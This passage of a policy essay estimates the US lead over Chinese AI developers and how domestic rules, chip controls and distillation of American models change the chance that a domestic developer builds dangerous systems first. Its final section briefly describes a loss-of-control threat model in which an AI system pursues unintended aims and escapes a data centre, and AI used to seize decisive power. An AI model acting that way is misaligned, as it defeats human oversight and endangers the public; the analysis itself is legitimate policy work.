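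The estimated lag also depends on how scores are converted into months. When scaling01 drew a trend line through each country's best models instead of looking for K3's nearest neighbours, the lags rose to 2.9 and 6.1 months. Epoch AI's figure of four months for open-weight models depends on a similar choice. The average score gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so at OpenAI's rate of progress the lag looks about twice as long.

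K3 was much further behind at hacking, so an overall score can hide a large gap in a skill that makes a system dangerous. The two governments' institutes tested K3 together for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

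Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every past model with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once all the leading models score close to 100 per cent on a test, it can't show which is ahead. But changing the tests makes scores from different years hard to compare.

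The researcher Sebastian Raschka compared models using one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he finds that open-weight models are mostly two to six months behind proprietary ones on the day of their release. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. That lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026, when Raschka updated his figures. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and grows by a day every day until its next release.

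Other recent estimates are higher. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December, gives a gap of six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that limits on chips and on copying American models could widen the gap to nine months, though he treats Epoch AI's hacking figure as a general one. Most of the evidence fits a gap of four to eight months for released models. The lower estimates come from Artificial Analysis's indexes, which favour the kinds of task Chinese models do best.

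### Models that companies have not released

All of these comparisons use release dates, but p depends on who builds a dangerous system first, even if the developer never releases it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind on released models. It adds two months for unreleased models, on the grounds that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The extra two months are the author's judgement, which outsiders can't check. If that judgement is about right, the actual US lead is eight or nine months. A Chinese company that began to hold its models back would look further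 behind than it was.

### From a lead to a forecast

An eight-month lead doesn't guarantee that an American company will be first, because the lead could change before anyone builds a dangerous system. As a rough model, suppose the best guess is that a Chinese company would build one eight months after an American company, and that errors around this guess follow a bell curve. The probability that an American company is first then depends on the size of a typical error (one standard deviation).

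| Expected lead | Typical error of 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 8 months | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

These figures equal p only if American rules bind every American developer and no third country is in contention. They also show why it matters when dangerous systems arrive. Since 2023 the lag on Epoch AI's index has ranged from 4 to 14 months, so a typical error of four to eight months is plausible for systems that arrive in the next year or two. For systems ten years away, even 16 months would be optimistic.

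Forecasting when Chinese models will catch up can also give a longer lag than the usual measure, which looks back to when the leader reached their present score. In July, scaling01's trend lines implied that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement, although K3 was only about five months behind by the usual measure. That measure ignores how far the leader has since moved ahead, and Mythos Preview was a large jump. The forecast may prove too long, because on Raschka's index Kimi K3.1 Pro had already matched Claude Fable 5.1, a later model than Mythos Preview, by early November.

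Finally, the expected American lead depends on which skill makes a system dangerous. If hacking matters most, the lead is larger than the general indexes suggest. It is smaller if the main danger is AI that can program well enough to build its own successors, because Chinese models are closest to American ones on long programming tasks, according to ChinaTalk.

### Computing power and chip controls

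The best reason to expect the American lead to last is the supply of advanced chips. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute calculates from the past relationship between computing power and ability that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks the actual lead is shorter mainly because Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation.

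A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling is worth a little over three months. If Chinese companies doubled their computing power while American companies added none, they would gain about three months and still be behind. The chip count is an estimate from incomplete data, and the conversion into months comes from a model that assumes the past relationship continues to hold.

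China's problem is that it can't get enough advanced chips and memory, not that its own chips are bad value. Epoch AI found that Huawei's Ascend 910B did a third of the calculations of Nvidia's H100 for a third of the price. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, from October 2026, reports that each of the American technology giants has more advanced computing power than all its Chinese competitors combined. Low revenue adds to the difficulty. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

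People who expect China to overtake the United States often point to strengths other than chips, several of which Zilan Qian examines in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but can't replace the chips it lacks. It trains many excellent researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Its supposed advantage in data matters less than it used to, because laboratories now use much of their computing power for later stages of training that need specialised data. Qian's figures are measurements, but she is making a judgement when she concludes that none of these strengths could change who leads during a slowdown. That judgement is reasonable as long as chips remain the tightest constraint.

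Who builds dangerous systems first depends partly on American policy. On 16 November 2026 Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A later administration could loosen the rules, or smugglers could get around them. Anthropic argues that in 2028 democracies could have a commanding lead or China could be close to the frontier, depending on whether the United States tightens chip controls and stops distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would hurt, which is a reason to trust its argument somewhat less, but the other sources agree with it about chips.

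Export controls on chips have not stopped China from staying within months of the US. DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 were both released while the controls were in force. We can't observe how large the US lead would be without the controls, so how much they contribute to it can only be inferred from the importance of chips.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The lead could change quickly once AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Acceleration alone wouldn't lengthen the lead in months, though people often assume that the leader would pull away. Suppose AI doubles the speed of an American company's research, and a Chinese company gets the same benefit when it reaches the same point eight months later. In those eight months the American company makes sixteen months of progress at the old speed, so the difference in ability grows. But the Chinese company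 still reaches each level eight months after the American one.

The lead in months grows only if the leader gets more out of the same AI researchers than its rivals do. A leader with more chips would, because it could run more copies of those researchers and more of their experiments. Acceleration also raises p by bringing dangerous systems closer, which leaves less time for surprises. If American companies are ahead when that happens, they are more likely to be first.

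However, ideas spread, which helps developers who are behind. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies followed OpenAI soon after it released the first reasoning model. Once rivals know that something is possible, they know where to put their effort. Rivals would learn less from a leader that kept its AI-made discoveries secret.

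The data don't yet show which effect is stronger. The Decoder reports that American and Chinese developers both say their models already speed up their research. Kimi K3 matched the best American model at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster. scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while the two fastest Chinese companies gained 14 and 16. The same author's trend lines for Artificial Analysis's index show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. These trends contradict each other, and none separates the effect of AI researchers from that of chips or copying.

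### Theft, secret projects and a change of priorities

A foreign government could also steal a finished American model. The theft would reduce the lead to almost nothing but leave p unchanged, because an American company would still have built the first dangerous system. Theft would lower p only if the thieves took a model shortly before it became dangerous and finished developing it first. They might do so by skipping tests that American law required, but they would have far fewer chips for further training. ChinaTalk lists model theft as one way Chinese companies might catch up but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

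Tests of public models can't detect a secret project, but a secret Chinese project would still need chips. If each American technology giant has more computing power than all its Chinese competitors together, even a project that took over every Chinese company's chips would have less computing power than any one of those giants. Uncounted chips, smuggled or hidden in military facilities, would weaken that argument. An American government project could matter too, because if Congress exempted military work from its rules, a military laboratory that built a dangerous system first wouldn't count towards p.

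An open change in Chinese priorities might have a larger effect than secrecy. China's computing power is spread over several competing companies, which also use it to serve their customers. If Beijing merged four equal companies into one project, that project would have four times the computing power of each. Based on the relationship behind the 13-month estimate, that increase would advance the project by six or seven months, which is most of the present lead. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a merger takes time and the United States could respond with one of its own.

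Chinese companies might also move away from imitation on their own. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to overtake. According to another report, he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, warned in July 2024 that China would remain a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality. If more companies took this view, the measured gap might widen for a while, but the chance of a Chinese company building dangerous systems first might still rise.

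### The leading country and the leading company

The United States leads other countries by more than any one American company leads the others. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only 30 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and both ranked above Kimi K3 in July. scaling01 found that the two companies were on basically the same path on Artificial Analysis's index. If one of them stopped, the other could replace it at the frontier within weeks, and p would hardly fall. If a federal law slowed every American company, no other company could replace them that quickly.

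However, the American lead may depend on few companies. In July, scaling01 found that Google was already behind the best Chinese models on the same index. By September, Meta and SpaceXAI had models ahead of K3, so the number of American companies ahead can change within months.

For other governments, p can be far lower. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3, from the leading French developer, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's o3 scored 147. A French law binding only French developers would have had little chance of covering the first dangerous system. France could raise its p through rules that foreign companies followed during development as well as at release. California is in a very different position because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

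### First place and the time after it

If dangerous systems arrive within about two years and the United States keeps its advantage in chips, p for a federal law that binds every American company is probably between 0.8 and 0.95, before allowing for the delay the law itself would cause. This range is a judgement based on an expected lead of about eight months, which is partly measured, and a guess about how much that lead could change. For systems that are much further away, roughly 0.6 or 0.7 is easier to defend.

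Even if p were 0.95, Americans might have little time to act on being first. AISI treats the gap in hacking skills between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before anyone can download something similar without safeguards. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and had shrunk to between four and seven months by the summer of 2026. AISI does not know whether open-weight models will match the latest jump in closed models as quickly.

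People who draw opposite conclusions about regulation often accept similar estimates of the US lead over China. David Sacks has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at eight or nine months but says it could survive a good deal of regulation. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with a slowdown, nobody had a clear answer.

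## What happens to the lead when one country slows its developers

A law that delays American companies by two months may shorten their lead by more or less than two months. The lead shrinks by more if compliance also slows their staff's other work, and by less if Chinese companies depend on American models and have to wait for them. Both effects influence d, the amount by which domestic rules lower the chance that a domestic developer is first. This amount also depends on whether a company can escape the rules by moving abroad and whether a foreign company has to obey them.

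### What compliance costs

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimated the cost of the lightest rules, disclosure laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which would add about 0.1 per cent to the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent instead. He added another 1 per cent for the rules he expected campaigners to seek next, outside audits and chips that report their location.

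If American companies can afford training runs ten times as large as China's, a 2 per cent rise in costs reduces that to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, so on his figures the laws shorten the US lead by three to six days. He expects that selling China better Nvidia chips would shrink the advantage to about twofold, which on the same scale would shorten the lead by eight months or more.

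Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these premises and rejects the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that safety work slows the whole company, because researchers wait for approvals, change their plans and attend more meetings. His example is Facebook, where he says the legal department, about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, slows the business by far more than its 2.5 per cent share of the staff. He also expects rules to accumulate, as financial rules did after 2008, and wonders whether the most sought-after young researchers would put up with more compliance. A reader replied that the strong researchers he knew mostly wanted AI built with care, and that many of them had moved to Anthropic.

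The friction Krishnan describes would shrink the lead more over time than Alexander's 2 per cent, which takes a few days off it once. Friction slows research, so the loss grows every year. If it made American companies 10 per cent slower and did not slow their rivals, the lead would shrink by a little over a month a year, and an eight-month lead would last six or seven years.

But Krishnan does not measure the friction, at Facebook or anywhere else, and Alexander had already multiplied his first figure by ten to allow for it. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and any effect on the American lead is too small to distinguish from its ordinary variation. Alexander's answer is probably closer to the truth for disclosure laws, but his calculation does not cover waiting periods or halts, which delay the work directly.

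Some rules may even lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that chips which report their location would be harder to smuggle. Krishnan replies that companies already guard models worth billions, and that stolen models did not explain Chinese progress when he wrote.

### How a follower uses the leader's work

Amodei treats the lead as fixed. In a passage that Qian quotes, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". This is true if Chinese companies keep their present speed whatever American companies do. Hindustan Times explains that sceptics compare China to a water-skier towed by a boat, who may at moments go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk prefers a comparison with drafting in cycling, where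 a rider close behind the leader meets less wind.

The best-documented form of drafting is distillation, in which the follower trains on a stronger model's answers and, if available, its step-by-step reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a follower can also use the stronger model to remove errors from its training data or to grade its own model's attempts at a task. Grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether another has correctly translated a large codebase into a new programming language.

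Copying lets the follower skip an expensive stage of training. Companies at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, so they have their models attempt hard problems repeatedly and reward the successes. American companies use more than half their computing power for this and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower can instead train its model on the finished solutions. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

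In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe resellers, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, that get around American companies' ban on Chinese customers. They conclude that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy.

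The volume of copying supports the claim that it is systematic, but doesn't show how much of a model's ability comes from it. The advisory also contains careless errors. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but they came out in August and September of that year. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House says Moonshot relied on both banned American chips in Thailand and data taken from American models.

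Knowledge also spreads through published research, an older channel than distillation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recalls that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Open-weight models spread knowledge too. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to analyse DeepSeek's methods. Because this exchange runs in both directions, it favours the follower less than distillation does.

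A leader can also help its rivals just by showing that something works. OpenAI said little about the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that this moved the contest from chips to algorithms, where Chinese companies could both innovate and follow.

Waiting makes some supplies cheaper too. ChinaTalk notes that leading companies pay a premium for new specialised data and for practice environments, the simulated tasks that models train on. Sellers often offer the same goods more widely a few months later for much less. In the article's example, a company that waits pays a tenth of the price for the same training and can spend the savings elsewhere.

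Finally, secrets get out when researchers change jobs or gossip at parties, and when spies break into networks. Arbel and Tokson cite at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company and suspect that others went unnoticed. Of the ways knowledge spreads, this one depends least on what a company chooses to release.

### How much drafting is worth

Nobody can directly measure how much the copied data helps Chinese models. CNAS explains that a researcher would have to train the same model with and without that data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and would need data that only the companies have. Test scores are inconclusive too. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science and lag on abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skills are easy to copy, or because Chinese companies put their limited chips into the skills that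 customers pay for.

The Institute for Progress estimates that American computing power alone should produce a 13-month lead, and that distillation closes about half of it. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both use this estimate. For Chinese companies, the 6.5 months gained are equivalent to having four times the chips. Epoch AI similarly concluded, though less precisely, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power several times over but probably doesn't close it. In its evidence, copying DeepSeek's R1 saved several times the computing power on one test and hundreds of times on another. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, thinks China's lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times.

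These estimates rest on a few of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. They fit the observed lag of six or seven months, but so would another explanation, that Chinese engineers get more out of each chip, in which case an American slowdown would not slow them. ChinaTalk rejects this explanation because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and Epoch AI observes that the largest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of computing power. Some experts think the alarm over distillation is greater than the evidence supports. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks distillation explains less than people debating it in Washington assume. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much it contributes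 before they restrict it.

ByteDance banned distilling other companies' models, and its founder acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result, according to Hindustan Times. This one case suggests that copying helps developers keep up. But ByteDance has other income and can get by with inferior models for a while, so its rivals might respond differently.

### ChinaTalk's two kinds of slowdown

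mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter article from the summer of 2026, asked whether slowing American models might slow everyone's, and admitted that the idea was speculation. In December ChinaTalk published the fullest attempt at an answer. China is six to seven months behind, the article estimates, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. The second figure adds the Institute for Progress's 6.5 months to the present gap. The author suspects that the true benefit is a little larger, since that estimate covers only distillation. The article then considers two kinds of American rule.

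One kind limits what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would remove a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up half its chips falls back by much less than half. If a rule let American companies use only a quarter of their present computing power to develop models, their sixteenfold advantage would become fourfold. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, that advantage would be worth 6.5 months instead of 13. The lead would be a little over three months if drafting still closed half of the gap, but there would be no lead if drafting were still worth a fixed 6.5 months.

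The true figure is probably closer to three months, because a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy. For the same reason, a follower can't overtake the leader by drafting alone. A limit on computing power would give China the lead only if it left American developers with less computing power than Chinese ones, which would take a cut of more than sixteenfold. Some proposals come close to that. The best-performing rule in Gan's model, which leaves 5 per cent of computing power for making AI more capable, could amount to a twentyfold cut, though the cut would be smaller if companies already use much of their computing power to serve customers.

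The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate in months, because nobody knows how much automation will speed up research. If automation doubles the speed and only American companies have to do without it, a Chinese company with equally good AI researchers would work twice as fast as they do and close an eight-month lead in about eight months. Since AI research is mostly programming, where Chinese models trail by the least, this restriction may be riskier for the lead than ChinaTalk's general conclusion suggests.

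The other kind of rule lets companies keep building but makes them test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk reaches a more hopeful conclusion about this kind. Delayed release would probably preserve the real lead and might lengthen it, since Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from. The article notes that this isn't strictly a slowdown, because capabilities inside the American companies would grow as fast as before. A government could combine delayed release with limits on computing power. American companies would lose some revenue, but according to ChinaTalk, probably not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

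According to the article, these results strengthen the case for American rules without an agreement with China. That follows only if drafting responds to American delays as the article assumes.

### Does drafting stop when releases stop?

Chinese companies are six or seven months behind the newest public American models, so they could keep learning from those models for months after the last release. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a model is most useful for teaching other models while it can do something they can't. That value fades as the Chinese companies catch up, but until then a pause in American releases would do little to slow them. If dangerous systems arrive within a few months of a new law, ChinaTalk's reasoning may therefore overstate how much slowing American developers would also slow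 Chinese ones.

The effect of a complete American halt is less clear. Chinese companies would match the best unreleased American models about eight months after the halt if the skills they had copied stayed useful and they kept their usual pace. If they slowed to the pace their own chips can support, ChinaTalk's figures imply roughly 15 months. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year lies between the two.

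A law that delays releases would leave rivals other ways to catch up. It doesn't stop theft, and it makes theft more attractive because stealing the newest model becomes the only way to get it. Staff would still change jobs. Companies would probably still announce what their unreleased models can do, to impress investors or warn the public, and rivals would learn from these announcements which methods are worth trying. Companies might also give selected customers early access, which resellers could exploit.

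Chinese companies would adapt as well. They now have little reason to build the expensive systems that produce original training data, because copying is cheaper. Six months without new American models to copy would give them a reason. If imitation makes it harder to overtake, as ByteDance's founder believes, a long delay might end the copying that keeps Chinese companies behind. AI Under Heaven raises the worse possibility that a Chinese company might distil a system able to improve itself, and China would then never need to copy again. Chinese researchers doubt this would be easy, according to Hindustan Times, because self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies reliant on copying haven't built.

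The strongest reason to doubt that Chinese developers would slow down with American ones is that American companies are already trying to stop distillation, the training of rival models on their own models' outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If these defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, but each month of American delay would shorten it by close to a full month, because Chinese progress would no longer depend much on American releases.

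The defences may not hold, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that a customer who uses Claude for programming still sees the code it writes and the actions it takes, and can train a model on both without seeing the hidden reasoning. Fedasiuk thinks a ban on distillation is unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy.

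Cutting the number of messages collected by 99 per cent might still leave enough data to copy a model. Five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months, and 1 per cent of that is 1.8 million. Lambert's estimate for an earlier campaign, which CNAS cites, implies roughly 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange. At that length, the remaining messages would contain at least 17 billion tokens. Epoch AI found that about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, though R1 is old and newer models may take far more data to copy.

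Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against copying would mainly slow updates to existing Chinese models, while the large training runs behind each new generation depend on access to computing power. A delay in American releases would presumably also slow updates more than new generations.

### A six-month delay in numbers

Suppose an American company would finish a dangerous system in month 0 and release it in month 2, and a Chinese company would match it in month 8. A new law delays the American release by six months, to month 8. The Chinese company still finishes in month 8 if it learns nothing from American releases, but in month 14 if it depends on them entirely. In both cases, the American company has had the system since month 0.

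If the law instead halts development for six months, the American company finishes in month 6 and releases in month 8. Because the release date is the same as before, the Chinese company also finishes at the same time as before, but the American lead is six months shorter.

| Share of the delay that the Chinese company also suffers | Chinese company finishes | American lead if only release is delayed | American lead if development is delayed |
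|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 8 | 8 months | 2 months |
| Half | Month 11 | 11 months | 5 months |
| All | Month 14 | 14 months | 8 months |

So a delay in release doesn't endanger first place even without drafting, but it has other drawbacks. In the top row, the American model and its Chinese equivalent are released in the same month. If the Chinese model is open-weight, defenders get no time to prepare with the American one unless they have private access to it. A release delay also does nothing to prevent accidents during internal use, so it may only slightly reduce the risk from a domestic developer. If lost revenue leaves American companies with fewer chips, they will take longer to finish future models.

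The bell-curve model from "Who is likely to build dangerous systems first" turns these leads into values of d. With an expected lead and a typical error of eight months each, p starts at 0.84. If a release delay lengthens the lead to 11 or 14 months, p rises to 0.92 or 0.96, so d is negative. The table below shows the results for rules that delay development. Its last column assumes that Chinese companies lose at most seven months, since that is roughly how much time they gain from drafting.

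| Delay to American development | d if Chinese companies lose no time | d if they lose half as much | d if they lose as much, up to seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few days (disclosure laws) | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 months | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 6 months | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 12 months | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

With the invented risks from the formula (0.20 for an unregulated domestic developer, 0.15 for a regulated one and 0.25 for a foreign one), a six-month halt lowers the total risk by 0.018 if Chinese companies lose no time and by 0.031 if they lose half as much time as the domestic developers. A year-long halt raises the risk by 0.011 in the first case and lowers it by 0.018 in the second. These figures leave out any extra safety work done during the longer halt, so they somewhat understate its value. Whether a long halt raises or lowers the risk can depend on the strength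 of drafting.

For a six-month halt, a d between 0.1 and 0.2 seems reasonable. Chinese companies would probably lose some time too, but at first they would lose less than half the length of the delay, while they still had recent American models to learn from. A waiting period such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days belongs near the two-month row if it applies once. If it applies to every new generation of models, the delays over three generations could add up to a six-month halt.

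### Moving abroad

All these figures assume that American companies stay within reach of the law. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) says governments face a choice between two risks. Companies can do their work wherever the rules are weakest if countries' rules differ, but if each country guards against this with its own demands, companies face conflicting rules. He expects groups of like-minded countries to harmonise their rules, but thinks the stakes will push governments towards isolation.

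How easily a company can avoid a domestic AI law depends on what the law covers. A law that applied only to training on American soil would be weak, because a company can train its models abroad without relocating. 80,000 Hours reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers there with Nvidia chips that American rules kept out of China, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. An American company could also train abroad and bring the model home, though a frontier model needs far more than 300 servers, and large enough data centres are harder to find.

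A law that applied to companies with an American headquarters would be harder to avoid, since a company would have to move its legal home and probably many of its staff. A law that applied to anyone selling to American customers would be harder still, because a company that moved to Canada would gain nothing unless it also gave up its largest market. If Congress combined all three conditions and restricted the export of chips and unreleased models, leaving would be slow and expensive. Few companies would attempt it to avoid a two-month wait, though they might to avoid an indefinite halt.

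States within a federation are in a weaker position than national governments. A company that left California for Texas would keep its data centres, its customers and most of its access to talent. California therefore has more reason than Congress to attach its rules to sales within the state.

### Binding foreign developers

The United States has less leverage over Chinese companies through its own market, because many of them give their best models away and the government has no sale to block. It could use sanctions instead. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and export blacklisting over covert distillation. Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

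Chips give Washington more direct power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators of these centres must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. According to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, cited by VOA, losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. The rule aims to deny computing power, not to make Chinese models safer. But the government could in principle grant permission on condition that the customer accept the same tests as American companies, and developers that accepted would then count towards p.

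A government whose own developers are unlikely to be first can still regulate foreign developers, as the European Union does. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

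Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model for its own evaluation, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also covers companies outside Europe, so it would apply to an American company's dangerous system as soon as the company offered it to Europeans.

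Like American checks at release, the EU's AI Act may apply too late. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and purely internal use generally doesn't count as putting a model on the market. The Act can still influence development indirectly. A company usually trains one model for all its customers, so a safeguard that Europe requires during training tends to protect people elsewhere too.

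The EU can influence foreign developers only while its market is worth the effort of complying. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU and blamed unpredictable European regulation. A Chinese company with little European revenue would lose less than Meta by leaving the market. The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk, but the Commission can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

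Unlike the United States, the EU can regulate strictly with little effect on its own chance of being first, because that chance is already small, so d is close to zero. The EU does give up earlier access to new models and perhaps some of its AI industry. Strict European rules could still cause the United States to lose its lead if they slowed American companies everywhere and Chinese companies ignored them.

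## How much it matters who is first

The risk of some kinds of catastrophe would be much higher with a foreign developer than with a domestic one, while the risk of others would be nearly the same.

### Loss of control, misuse and decisive power

The developer's country matters least when the danger is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that nobody gave it and people can't stop it. American and Chinese companies build their models in similar ways, and a system that escapes from an American data centre is no safer than one that escapes from a Chinese one. The developer's care does matter, but either country can have careful and careless companies.

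Misuse means using a system to do great harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. The developer matters more for misuse because it decides who gets the system and which requests the system refuses. A company can watch its customers and shut out dangerous ones if it keeps its model private, but not if it publishes the weights. The leading open-weight developers are now Chinese, but companies in either country can change their release policy.

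A state or company could also use AI to gain power that nobody else can resist. Technical safety does not prevent this, since the system may do exactly what its owner asks, so nearly everything depends on who the owner is. People will disagree about which owner is worse. An American official and a Chinese official would rank the outcomes in opposite orders, and someone in Brazil might fear both. Domestic developers pose this risk too, because a company or an elected government could use such a system to escape the control of voters and courts.

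If h0 and f include decisive power as well as misuse and loss of control, one way to divide the invented risks from the formula is:

| | Domestic developer first, no new rules (h0) | Foreign developer first (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Misuse | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Decisive power | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Suppose domestic rules remove 0.05 of the risk from loss of control, so that h1 is 0.15. As before, the rules then do net harm only if they reduce the country's chance of being first by more than half. Someone who leaves decisive power out of the calculation would accept a loss of up to about 70 per cent. Someone who puts the risk from Chinese dominance at 0.26 instead of 0.06 would accept a loss of at most a sixth. The estimate for a six-month halt was a d of 0.1 to 0.2 from a starting p of 0.84, which is a loss of about an eighth to a quarter. With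 these numbers, people who reject the halt do so because of who would hold power, not because they expect Chinese systems to escape more often.

### Ratings and tests of the developers

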